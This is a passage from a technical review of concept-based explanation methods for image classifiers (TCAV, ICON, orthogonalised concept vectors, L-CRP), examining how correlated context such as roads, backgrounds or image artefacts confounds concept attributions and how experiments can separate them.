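Rahman and colleagues' experiments include a clear case of a confounded probe dataset. They trained a network to recognise "blue-whitish veil", a hazy area over a lesion, using labels that another model had estimated. Almost no image had a clear veil, so the groups with high and low estimates differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures. TCAV still identified "veil" as the network's most important concept. Rahman and colleagues call this success circular because TCAV's concept images came from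 the same estimates and shared their bias. A network that had mostly learned to recognise vessels would also have passed this test.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and uses it to recognise the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. To compare the two, they trained linear classifiers for concepts on the activations of a ResNet18 and measured average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks images with the concept near the top. They adjusted the scores to what they would be if concepts and classes were equally common.

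The median score was 7.6 per cent for Broden concepts and 37.5 per cent for the 365 scenes. For birds, it was 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for species. The explanations did not mainly use the easier concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues picked ten scenes at random and found the five most important concepts for each, using a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concept vectors. For every scene, at least one of the five was harder to recognise than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3 per cent, all five were harder, ranging from "toilet" at 39.9 per cent to "screen door" at 9.6 per cent.

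The comparison somewhat exaggerates how hard the concepts are to recognise, because the network had learned the scenes by adjusting all its layers, whereas the concept classifiers had to use activations from a network trained for another task. However, using activations from a scene classifier did not change the results significantly. A classifier CAV is also a linear classifier on fixed activations, so a concept that such a classifier can't recognise will not have a good CAV.

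Testing a concept that is hard to detect in the activations can also inflate measured sensitivity. If the activations contain only a weak trace of a screen door but clear signs of a bathroom, a classifier may rely mostly on the bathroom, as in the two-channel example with a noisy concept channel. The "screen door" vector would then largely represent "bathroom", so the TCAV score for the bathroom class would almost inevitably be high.

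Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to recognise than the class, a condition they call necessary but not sufficient. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues later found that probes trained without the concept were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, which supports this caution. A concept may seem easy to recognise only because its surroundings are easy to recognise.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

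Random comparison images, the choice of layer and the positional pattern of a single vector mainly make scores unstable. They raise a score about as often as they lower it, unless the analyst picks the highest score. The instability can be severe. In Rahman and colleagues' study, TCAV's rankings of concepts had an average correlation of 0.32 between networks that differed only in their random seed.

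Other choices inflate sensitivity systematically. Using the t-test with fixed concept images makes accidental effects look significant, and counting only the signs of effects gives small but consistent effects the same score as large ones. Both errors can exaggerate a negative influence as easily as a positive one. The vector picks up something other than the concept when the example photographs share a background or position, when the comparison images differ from them in more than the concept, or when the concept is hard to recognise. If the output rises with whatever was added, the score is too high, and using new random images does not correct it.

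A permutation test and a measure of effect size correct the errors of the t-test and of counting signs, but they can't correct a concept vector contaminated by context. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the label "car" and both cars and roads, so a "car" vector that mostly represents road will still differ from the shuffled vectors and can pass even the strictest version of the test.

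## Can the effect of a concept be told apart from that of things correlated with it?

If every photograph of a wheel also shows a road, experimenters cannot tell from the photographs alone which of the two a network uses. They can find out by making images that have one without the other, and the best evidence for TCAV comes from experiments of this kind.

### Photographs with and without captions

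In the caption experiment described at the start, Kim and colleagues replaced each correct caption by a random word, such as "rabbit", with probability p, the noise level. At p = 0 the caption always named the class, so a network could learn to classify the training images from the caption, the picture or both. A network that relied on the caption should fail on pictures without captions.

All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but the results for cucumbers varied. The networks trained with more noise, which made the caption less useful, were more accurate on cucumbers without captions. Their TCAV scores for the cucumber picture were also higher.

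TCAV could distinguish the caption from the picture even at p = 0, where the two were perfectly correlated in the training data, because the caption vectors came from images in which all the other pixels were shuffled. Correlation in a network's training data is therefore not an obstacle in itself if the analyst can break it in the probe dataset.

The known answer in this experiment is only approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the picture is enough for the network, but a network that uses both cues could also score well. De Santis and colleagues' later version with wrong letter tags is stricter because it makes the two cues conflict. Kim and colleagues report the comparison for only two of the three classes, which gives eight cases. Neither experiment can show whether the method separates a cab from the street around it.

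### Dogs pasted into bamboo forests

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) built a larger test by pasting ten kinds of object from COCO into photographs of ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each combination. Yang and Kim trained two ResNet50 networks on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. When the objects were removed, the object network's accuracy fell to chance while the scene network lost no accuracy, and when the scenes were removed, the reverse happened. Objects therefore matter far more to the object network than to the scene network, so an attribution method should give them a higher score in the object network.

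The measure is the difference between the two scores. TCAV had the largest difference of the methods tested, just ahead of Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps from gradients in the last convolutional layer.

In a finer-grained version, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, pasting a dog into every image of one kind of scene for the first network, two kinds for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog identifies the scene when it appears in only one kind, but it becomes less useful as it appears in more, and is useless when it appears in all ten. Yang and Kim checked this by removing the dog from images of bamboo forests, which always had one in training, and measuring how much accuracy fell. TCAV scores tracked that drop more closely than any other method's scores did.

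However, the loss of accuracy shrank abruptly. It was 14 to 21 points when one to six kinds of scene had dogs, and at most 2 points when seven or more did. A method could correlate highly with these figures just by telling the two groups of networks apart.

The benchmark can expose a method that gives an object the same importance whether or not the network depends on it, but it cannot show whether a particular score is right, because the researchers know only which network depends on the object more. It also provides little evidence about correlated concepts. Yang and Kim fitted the "dog" vector by comparing dogs pasted into all kinds of scene with the same kinds of scene without any object, so the vector could not include any particular scene. It could include "pasted object" in general, with its hard edges, because the comparison images had no pasted objects. Yang and Kim describe the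 benchmark as an easier test than real photographs and say that passing it does not guarantee a method will be correct on them. The benchmark is also not independent evidence for TCAV, since Kim led the work that introduced the method.

### Correlations that an analyst cannot break

Most audits have to use photographs as they are, but an analyst who suspects an artefact can at least hold the class fixed, for example by fitting a "sticking plaster" vector only on melanomas with and without plasters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this as usually necessary, because otherwise the vector also picks up the features that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions. The method needs enough images with and without the concept in the same class, which rules out a concept like "wheel" for the class "minivan", since hardly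 any photographs show a minivan without wheels. It also doesn't remove correlations within the class, such as plasters appearing mainly on patients from one clinic.

Some researchers instead treat known correlations as approximate ground truth. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. It argues that a network trained on hair colour may learn to use neckties as a shortcut, so "necktie" should get a low TCAV score for the class "blonde". But a "necktie" vector fitted on such photographs probably also represents "man". A low score therefore does not show that the network uses neckties, because the score would also be low if the network ignored them and used other male features.

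### How ICON divides the variation in a layer

Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate the influence of correlated variables such as age and income, and they usually analyse all the variables together. In August 2026, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues applied this approach to neural networks in *ICON decomposition*. Their method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the label the network is meant to predict.

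The analyst needs a few hundred images with a label for every concept. Let H be the table of activations, with one row per image, and C the table of concept labels with the outcome as an extra column. After every column has been scaled to the same spread, the method has four steps:

1. Find one weighted sum of the activations and one weighted sum of the labels that vary together as much as possible. Formally, choose weights u and w of length 1 that maximise Cov(Hu, Cw). This technique is called partial least squares.
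2. Subtract what this pair explains from both tables and repeat. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance between the tables.
3. For each pair, rank the concepts and the outcome by the size of their weights in w. Then predict the pair's activation sum Hu from the labels, adding one label at a time in this order, and credit each label with only the variation it explains beyond the labels already added.
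4. Add up each label's credit over all pairs and divide by the total variation in the layer.

If γ_i describes how strongly pair i is present in each activation and Δ_(i,k) is the credit from step 3, the importance of concept k is

I_k = Σ_i ‖γ_i‖² · Δ_(i,k) / Var(H).

These shares and the share that no label explains add up to 1, so analysts can compare them across layers, and compare yes/no concepts with measurements such as age. They cannot make either comparison with TCAV scores.

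Step 3 contains the main decision. When two labels explain the same variation, the one with the larger weight gets all of it.

### Variation that two concepts share

To see why a rule is needed, suppose "wheel" and "road" have a correlation of 0.8, as in the two-channel example, and we apply the method directly to the outputs of two networks. The first network's output is road, and the second's is wheel + 2 × road. The table gives the percentage of variation in each output that different rules assign to wheel and road.

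| Rule | Output uses only road: wheel / road | Output uses both: wheel / road |
|---|---|---|
| Each label alone | 64 / 100 | 82 / 96 |
| Only what a label adds to the other | 0 / 36 | 4 / 18 |
| Shared part split evenly | 32 / 68 | 43 / 57 |
| ICON: shared part to the stronger label | 0 / 100 | 4 / 96 |
| If wheels and roads were unrelated | 0 / 100 | 20 / 80 |

In the network that uses both, wheel alone accounts for 4 per cent of the variation and road alone for 18. Either label could explain the other 78 per cent, because wheels and roads usually appear together. The data do not determine how to divide this share between them, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability, and more images of the same kind would not help. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this and present their rule as a convention chosen to reduce false alarms.

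The convention is exactly right for the network that uses only road. In the network that uses both, it reduces wheel to 4 per cent, a fifth of what wheel would explain if the two were unrelated, so an analyst could easily dismiss wheel as irrelevant. If the network used both equally, the shares would be 90 and 10 per cent, and chance differences in the sample would decide which label got the larger share.

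ICON can also attribute a concept's effect to the outcome. Suppose a melanoma classifier relies partly on rulers and partly on real signs of melanoma. Its output will probably vary more closely with the diagnosis than with rulers, so ICON will attribute the variation that both labels explain to the diagnosis, and only what rulers explain beyond the diagnosis to rulers.

An incomplete list of concepts has the opposite effect. If the analyst has no labels for road, ICON assigns 64 per cent of the first network's output to wheel and leaves the remaining 36 per cent unexplained. Rane and colleagues point out that a large unexplained share can warn of a missing concept, but here ICON attributes most of road's influence to wheel. They recommend supplying every available label, which for photographs of cars would mean labels for road, buildings and sky as well as for cars.

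### Simulated images with known causes

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on ToyBrains, a program that draws simple images of coloured shapes. They defined 100 concepts. Fifteen of these affected the images, and two of those 15 also affected the outcome. Another 60 did not affect the images but correlated with one of the 15 at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The researchers found the right answer for each layer by computing how much of its variation came from changing each concept in the program.

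The experiment used 90 small networks, and every method received the same 500 images and 30 concepts for each network. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between each concept's estimated and true shares of the importance, so an error of 0.22 means the method assigned 22 per cent of the importance to the wrong concepts. In every layer, the best of the seven other methods was a standard statistical measure.

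| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (each label alone) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (what each label adds to the others) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (what each label adds to the others) |

ICON's advantage came mainly from rejecting concepts that were merely correlated. A linear probe gave concepts with no effect 8 to 12 times as much importance at a correlation of 0.6 as at zero, while ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much. ICON's error also hardly changed as the list grew from 5 to 100 concepts, while every other method's error rose.

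Rane and colleagues note that part of the gap between ICON and the probes or CAVs comes from a difference in units. The true answer is a share of a layer's variation, which ICON estimates but a TCAV score does not. This objection doesn't apply to the statistical measures in the table.

The simulation also leaves out the case in which the rule is most likely to fail, where two correlated concepts both influence the images. The 15 concepts that affected the images were independent of each other, so whenever two concepts on the list were correlated, at least one had a true importance of zero.

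Even a correct measure of a concept's share of importance in an inner layer may not reflect its importance to the output. Thirteen of the 15 concepts affected the images but not the outcome. Together they accounted for 72 to 84 per cent of the true importance two layers before the output, but only 1 or 2 per cent at the output, because the networks had discarded them by then. Rane and colleagues therefore advise following a concept through several layers instead of relying on one.

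### An artefact that the network had never seen

The second test used the ISIC 2019 photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues added the round edge of a microscope lens to between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanoma images and trained a VGG16 on each version of the dataset. Networks trained on more images with the lens edge lost more accuracy when it was removed, up to 7 points. The share that ICON attributed to the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43 per cent.

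They then took the network trained without any lenses and changed only the auditing dataset, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network could not have learned the lens as a sign of melanoma, so the lens's importance in the last two layers should stay near zero. ICON's estimate stayed below 1 per cent throughout. The linear probe's estimate rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 per cent, and the scores from both classifier and pattern CAVs stayed high and fluctuated.

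A further test used a network that had learned the lens but had never seen a stamped time. The network was audited for the stamp on images where the stamp appeared with the lens increasingly often. ICON again stayed below 1 per cent. Pattern CAVs gave about 9 per cent, and classifier CAVs varied between 0.5 and 11 per cent from one auditing dataset to the next. Pahde, who proposed pattern CAVs, co-wrote the study, which counts in its favour.

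These percentages are shares among 18 labels (nine artefacts and nine diagnoses), so an equal split would give each label 5.6 per cent. They exclude unexplained variation, which was about 80 per cent or more in every inner layer and around half at the output.

The right answer is assumed to be zero, but an unfamiliar black ring might change a network's output even if the network never learned to use it. The researchers inserted the lenses themselves, so they could have measured the change by running each image with and without a lens.

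In every test with a high correlation, the right answer was also zero, which favours a rule that gives everything to the stronger label. When the network did use the lens, Rane and colleagues audited it on images where lens and melanoma correlated at only 0.30. The two labels then share 9 per cent of their variation, so the rule had little effect on the result. It is unknown how well ICON would detect a learned shortcut at a correlation of 0.9.

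### Two networks that read brain scans

In the last experiments, nobody knew the right answer. Rane and colleagues trained a network on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to distinguish binge drinkers from people who never binge. The network was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They audited it with 30 concepts, including sex, income, health and scanner settings. At the output, ICON gave sex the largest share of any concept, and drinking explained almost nothing more. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, along with drinking and several health measures.

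As a check, the researchers trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3 per cent, so about two thirds of the original network's advantage over guessing had disappeared. This supports the finding about sex, which both methods had made, but does not show that the probe was wrong about the health measures. Retraining also changes the network, as in ROAR, so the result reflects the information available in the scans as much as the information the first network used.

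The other network estimated a person's age from a scan, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77 per cent of the variation in its output to age and less than 1 per cent to a few other concepts combined. The probe ranked employment status, sex, reaction time, household income and blood pressure highest after age. Retired people are older, so a probe can predict employment from anything that reveals age, even though a scan does not show whether someone has a job.

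Rane and colleagues checked the five concepts that each method had ranked highest after age, eight in all because the lists overlapped. In one check, they selected test participants so that a concept was no longer correlated with age. If the network used income, for example, as a clue to age, its error should be larger on this group than on a matched group with the usual correlation. The error changed by at most 0.07 years for any concept, and no change was statistically significant. They could not test employment status this way, which the probe had ranked first, because the youngest groups contained no retired people.

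The other check was whether the network's estimate still varied with a concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. It did so only for the date of the scan, reaction time and alcohol use, the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age.

The agreement is impressive but less decisive than it looks, because both methods measure what a concept adds once the others are known and so should tend to agree. Four of ICON's top five concepts had nearly the same score, 0.1 per cent, so their order could easily change. Blood pressure narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0065 against a threshold of 0.0063. The check on selected participants is stronger evidence against the probe, since it measures the network's errors directly.

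All of these tests come from the team that developed ICON. The most useful independent test would examine a network known to use two correlated concepts with different weights. Rane and colleagues list other limits. ICON assumes that a layer encodes concepts linearly, the unexplained share does not distinguish missing concepts from non-linear ones, and any concept it flags still needs a targeted test.

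### Turning concept vectors to right angles

ICON leaves the concept vectors as they are and divides the credit. Erogullari and colleagues instead change the vectors so that they no longer overlap. They start from pattern CAVs for all 40 CelebA attributes, including the entangled pair "beard" and "necktie", and adjust all the vectors together to minimise

L = L_CAV + α · Σ_(i≠j) (v_i · v_j)²,

where L_CAV measures how well each vector fits its own concept and the vectors have length 1. The sum is zero only if every pair is at right angles. With α = 0 the vectors stay as they were, and with a very large α they end up at right angles but no longer represent the concepts.

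In the two-channel example, the pattern CAV for the concept is (0.78, 0.62), and by symmetry the one for the context is (0.62, 0.78). Their cosine similarity is 0.98. Turning both outwards by the same angle until they are perpendicular gives the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The method works here without any image of the concept in new surroundings, because the true directions happen to be perpendicular.

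The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular in both VGG16 and ResNet18. To test whether they still fitted their concepts, Erogullari and colleagues measured how often a vector ranked an image with the concept above one without it. On average, this rate changed little for moderate values of α and fell sharply for large ones. But vectors can rank images well because of context, as the probes trained without the concept did, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the new directions are right.

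The tests that altered activations are more informative. When Erogullari and colleagues used an image generator to alter faces, the original "necktie" vector also added a moustache and glasses, while the adjusted vector added the necktie with much less effect on other features. These are selected examples rather than measurements.

They also ran a controlled, quantitative test. They stamped a time on 40 per cent of the photographs of blonde people and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that a VGG16 would learn the stamp as a shortcut. They added a white box to half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the rest. They then removed the component along the "stamp" vector from the activations. With the original vector, the network became slightly more accurate on photographs that all had the stamp, but much less accurate on clean ones, because the removal also damaged other features. With the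 adjusted vector, the network did well on both, and a larger share of the "stamp" heatmap fell on the stamp. The box and the stamp are separate objects that the researchers added, so there is little reason for a network to represent them similarly.

### When related concepts should stay similar

Two concept vectors can be similar because the concepts occur together in the photographs or because the network computes them from the same features. Cosine similarity does not distinguish these causes, and the penalty removes the similarity in both cases.

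Suppose that a network represents "beard" as (1, 0) and "moustache" as (0.6, 0.8), since both raise a channel for facial hair, and that the analyst has balanced the photographs so that both vectors are correct. Turning the vectors equally outwards until they are at right angles gives (0.95, −0.32) for "beard" and (0.32, 0.95) for "moustache". If the output depends only on the second channel, a beard has no effect on it, and the original beard vector correctly gives a sensitivity of 0. The adjusted vector gives a sensitivity of −0.32 in every image and a TCAV score of 0, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that beards lower the output.

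CelebA has many such cases. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" had very similar vectors, and a smile lifts the cheeks and often opens the mouth. A "smiling" vector orthogonal to the other two would represent what remains of a smile without those features. In VGG16, "Young" lost more ranking accuracy than any other attribute, possibly because youth in a photograph consists largely of other attributes on the list, such as hair that is not grey.

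Erogullari and colleagues let the analyst set a larger or smaller penalty for chosen concept pairs, so the vectors for "necktie" and "beard" can move apart while those for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" stay close. The analyst must know in advance which similarities come from the photographs. The analyst faces the same choice when subtracting a false-positive vector, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did for "car".

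Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, give conditions under which methods that discover concepts without labels are guaranteed to find the true components. For methods such as PCA, which look for perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, their guarantee holds only if the true components are uncorrelated and the network represents them at right angles. They call the second condition arguably strong. Independent component analysis, another classical method, does not need right angles but requires the components to be statistically independent. Concepts such as beards and neckties, or wheels and roads, are not independent of each other.

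To tell correlated components apart, Leemann and colleagues search for directions whose gradients fall on separate pixels. A small change to a bird's wing alters different pixels from a small change to its head, even if wing and head colours usually go together. They prove that the method recovers correlated components if the network represents all of them linearly and responds to nothing else.

This criterion works when the concept and the background occupy different parts of the picture. A beard and a necktie could be separated however often they occur together, but a shirt's red color and its stripes could not, because changing either alters the same pixels. A looser version of the criterion allows such overlap, as long as the two changes are orthogonal as vectors of pixel values.

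## When an explanation points to context, is the network itself using it?

Removing road from a "car" vector changes the explanation but not the network. If the network relies on roads to recognize cars, a faithful explanation must include them. To find out whether the network uses roads or only the vector captures them, an analyst needs evidence about the network that does not depend on a fitted vector.

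### Tracing relevance through single channels

A method can avoid fitting a vector by treating every channel of a layer as a concept. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) did this in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They studied four convolutional networks, the segmentation networks UNet and DeepLabV3+, which assign a class to every pixel, and the object detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. Their method needs no labelled example photographs, so road cannot enter the explanation through a probe dataset.

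The method, L-CRP, is the single-channel forerunner of glCA. Like glCA, it passes an output score backward through the network by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but at the chosen layer it keeps only one channel's relevance. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels influenced the output through that channel. Summing the channel's relevance over all positions gives its importance to the prediction.

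A segmentation network scores every class at every pixel instead of predicting boxes, so L-CRP starts from the "horse" scores at all pixels where "horse" scores highest. To name a channel, the researchers look at the image regions where it had the most relevance, but a person still has to choose the name and may choose a poor one.

In the main L-CRP example, a network segments a horse in a photograph that also shows a rider and a hurdle. An ordinary LRP heatmap shows only which pixels mattered. L-CRP splits the relevance among channels. The heatmap for one channel, which the researchers call "vertical bar", highlights the hurdle, so part of the evidence for "horse" passed through a channel that responds to bars. A list of the most active channels would have been less informative, because some of them may respond to the rider without affecting the "horse" output.

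### How much of a channel's evidence lies outside the object

To find such channels automatically, Dreyer and colleagues compute a context score, the share of a channel's positive attribution that falls outside the object:

C = mean over images of [ Σ_(p,q) m̄(p, q) · a⁺(p, q) / Σ_(p,q) a⁺(p, q) ],

where a⁺ is the positive attribution at pixel (p, q), and m̄ is 1 outside the object and 0 inside. For a single image, this is 1 minus the localisation score. For the detectors, the object's area is its bounding box, so the water between a surfer's legs counts as part of the surfer, and the score understates context.

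The same channel can respond to context for one class and to the object itself for another. In YOLOv6, a channel for wavy textures responded to blankets on beds, birds' feathers and the water around boats. The researchers therefore compute a separate score for each class.

They checked the scores by changing the background. In 60 detections, they replaced or half covered everything outside the object with grey, a random colour or one of two kinds of noise, and measured how much each channel's relevance R changed:

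S = Σ_j w_j · |R(x_j) − R(x̃_j)| / max( |R(x_j)|, |R(x̃_j)| ),

where x̃_j is image x_j with the new background and the weights w_j favour images in which the channel was important. S is 0 if the relevance stays the same and 1 if it disappears. A channel with a high context score should also have a high S.

With L-CRP heatmaps, the two had a correlation of 0.69 and typically differed by 16 to 20 percentage points. With plain activation maps, the correlation was almost as high, at 0.65, but they differed by 36 to 48 points. Activation maps overestimate context because they do not single out the object that the network is detecting. In a picture with several giraffes, a channel for spotted skin is active on all of them, so the other giraffes count as background.

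This check supports the heatmaps, but S also depends on how much the noise changes the output score. LRP distributes that score, so if noise in the background halves the "horse" score, the relevance of a channel that responds only to horses' heads will tend to halve too, and S would be 0.5. Dividing each channel's relevance by the total would correct for this, but the formula does not do so.

### Switching channels off

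A stronger test of whether the network uses a channel is to switch it off. Dreyer and colleagues call their version of this test concept flipping. They ranked the channels of a layer by importance, set their activations to zero one after another, and recorded how far the output fell. They did this for 100 predictions in about 20 layers of each network. The table gives the area between the original output and the falling curve, and a larger area means a more faithful ranking. Of the three LRP rules, LRP-ε does not favour positive contributions, LRP-γ favours them to some extent, and LRP-z⁺ ignores negative ones.

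| Channels ranked by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 4.54 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.42 |
| LRP-γ | 4.51 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 4.24 | 2.52 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.41 | 3.79 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| Gradient | 4.45 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Activation | 2.83 | 2.10 | 1.49 | 0.82 |

Activation came last in every network, and the areas for LRP-ε were 55 to 73 per cent larger than those for activation. Activation also came last when the researchers started with all channels at zero and restored the most important ones first. A channel's activation shows that something is in the picture, but not whether the prediction depended on it, which relevance estimates.

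Pixel deletion is an unfair test of a heatmap for one concept. Concept flipping avoids this problem because the ranking includes all the channels. If a channel for hurdles affects the "horse" output, a faithful ranking should put it near the top.

The researchers also tested particular kinds of context. YOLOv6 detected a frisbee in a photograph with a dog, but missed the frisbee after they painted the dog out. Setting the "dog" channels to zero lowered the "frisbee" score by about 6 per cent in images with a dog, and had no significant effect in images without one. This difference suggests that the channels respond specifically to dogs, but the images without dogs are a limited control, because setting a channel to zero changes nothing if it was already inactive. The 6 per cent fall seems small compared with a lost detection. Other channels may also carry information about the dog, or the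 frisbee may have been close to the detection threshold.

Surfboards gave a clearer result. In the training data, 97 per cent of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5 per cent of people appear with a surfboard. Switching off "person" channels lowered "surfboard" scores more than switching off "surfboard" channels lowered "person" scores. In some images, the detector missed the surfboard after the researchers switched off three of the layer's 512 channels. The relevance that Motzkus and colleagues traced to surfboards in "person" detections may therefore be real but minor, although their study used different detectors.

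### What happens when the background changes

Experiments on classifiers can show reliance on context without any attribution method. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built the standard test from ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as "dog", "vehicle" and "insect". They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. The background comes from the same class in one version, Mixed-Same, and from a random class in the other, Mixed-Rand. Both versions have edges left by the cutting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a network relies on a matching background. The objects must also match, so *Inference Dynamics* (2026) keeps only pairs of images that show the same object in the same place.

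Five networks pre-trained on ImageNet lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when the backgrounds no longer matched the objects. ResNet50 lost the least, falling from 82.3 to 76.3 per cent. Networks trained on only the nine classes lost 13 to 22 points. They also recognised 42 to 46 per cent of the images from the background alone, compared with 12 to 21 per cent for the pre-trained networks and 11 per cent for guessing. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the pre-trained networks relied less on backgrounds.

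They also found that, for 87.5 per cent of objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, since they searched many backgrounds for each object. They report that a network needed the background to classify 35 per cent of images correctly, but this figure compares pasted images with untouched photographs, so it includes mistakes caused by the pasting.

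More recent networks still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 networks, 17 of them convolutional, on about 954,000 pasted images. They ordered the images by how different the object's class was from the class that originally stood in front of the background. For two classes i and j, the difference is

D = 1 − cos(u_i, u_j),

where u_i and u_j are the weights for the two classes in a network's last layer. They averaged it over ten networks after putting the values on a common scale. Every one of the 35 networks became less accurate as D grew, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant backgrounds. The average decline was 14.5 points, and 9.9 after the researchers accounted for the object's size and position and for how difficult each object and background was in general. The trend does not hold for every background: on 76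 of the 260 they used, accuracy tended to rise with distance. Recent vision transformers show a similar dependence on the older test, where *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports losses of 11 and 12 points between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand for two common training methods.

How much the background matters depends on the object. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared accuracy with the same objects on plain grey. Across 20 classifiers, accuracy on aeroplanes fell by 4 points on clouds and by 51 on buildings. Accuracy on dogs changed by no more than about 2 points on any background. So a finding that a network relies on context for one class does not carry over to another.

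Li then used these 20 classifiers to choose the hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects, and tested it on other classifiers with new photographs. Their average accuracy was 43.7 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for random assignments. To rule out the pasting itself as the cause, Li included only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy hardly changed when objects were pasted back onto their own backgrounds. Most of the loss came from two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

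Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted concept vectors in ResNet50. On new backgrounds, the accuracy of their classifier probes fell from 83 to 55 per cent, a loss of more than four fifths of their margin above guessing. In Xiao and colleagues' test, ResNet50's own accuracy fell from 96 per cent on untouched photographs to 76 per cent on random backgrounds, a loss of about a quarter of its margin. Both falls include errors caused by the pasting itself. The comparison is rough, because the images and tasks differ and the probes' fixed threshold exaggerates their loss, but it suggests that fitting the vectors introduced much context that the network itself uses far less.

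### Four cases

A vector can be aligned with its concept or not, and the network can use the concept or only its context. The earlier "minivan" example, with one activation for wheels and one for road, can illustrate all four combinations. Both activations equal 1 in the photograph. The "wheel" vector is either aligned (1, 0) or not aligned (0.6, 0.8). The "minivan" output equals either the wheel activation or the road activation, so it starts at 1 in every case.

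The table shows the results of four tests. The heatmap breaks down the concept score by position. Replacing the background sets the road activation to 0, deletion removes all the pixels the heatmap marks, and ablation removes the component along the vector.

| Vector | Network uses | Heatmap marks | Output on a new background | Output after deletion | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
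| Aligned | wheels | wheels | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned | only road | wheels | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Misaligned | wheels | wheels and road | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Misaligned | only road | wheels and road | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |

Localisation and ablation are enough to identify two cases in which the vector is aligned. The heatmap stays on the wheels in both, but ablation lowers the output if the network uses wheels and has no effect if it uses only road.

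If the concept vector for "wheel" is misaligned, ablation and deletion both lower the output whether the network uses wheels or road, so the analyst needs localisation and background replacement instead. If the heatmap includes road but the output does not fall when the background is replaced, the context comes from the vector. If the output does fall, the network relies on road, and the explanation correctly highlights road but mislabels it "wheel".

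Localisation and background replacement are also the only pair of tests that separates all four cases. Deletion and ablation alone give nearly the same result in three of them. An analyst who has no masks to measure localisation can instead record the concept score along with the output when replacing the background. The score stays at 1 for the aligned vector and falls from 1.4 to 0.6 for the misaligned one.

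The localisation test works only with a heatmap of the concept score. A glCA heatmap can make the misaligned vector look aligned. If the network uses the wheels but not the road, the road activation has no relevance to pass on, so the heatmap marks only the wheels.

A heatmap can spread onto the background even if the evidence comes from the object. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that two vision transformers predicted the correct class at about 90 per cent of background positions, and that this share dropped steeply when the researchers covered the object. Wide receptive fields could have a similar effect in convolutional networks. The change in the concept score on new backgrounds is therefore a safer test of alignment than the heatmap alone.

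A network may also use both the wheels and the road, with one as a backup for the other. If its output is the larger of the two activations, the output stays at 1 when either the background is replaced or the wheels are removed, and falls to 0 only when both are done. So if the output stays the same when the background is replaced, the network can do without the road but may still use it.

Finally, changing the background leaves both the wheels and the rest of the minivan in place, so a network that recognises minivans by their bodywork would pass the background test as easily as one that uses wheels. To tell the two networks apart, the analyst has to remove the wheels and keep the bodywork.

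### When using context is legitimate

Relying on context is sometimes reasonable. Xiao and colleagues point out that people do it too, and that it may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. For example, a white shape on open water is probably a boat, and a detector that ignored the water would lose useful evidence.

Ignoring the background also has a price. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, and it was 17.3 points more accurate on such images than an ordinary network. On untouched photographs, however, it was less accurate. Whether context helps overall depends on how often the usual surroundings are missing where the network will operate. If using context gains g points on ordinary images and costs l points on unusual ones, it raises average accuracy as long as the share of unusual images is below

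g / (g + l).

With l = 17.3 and a gain of, say, 5 points, the limit is 22 per cent.

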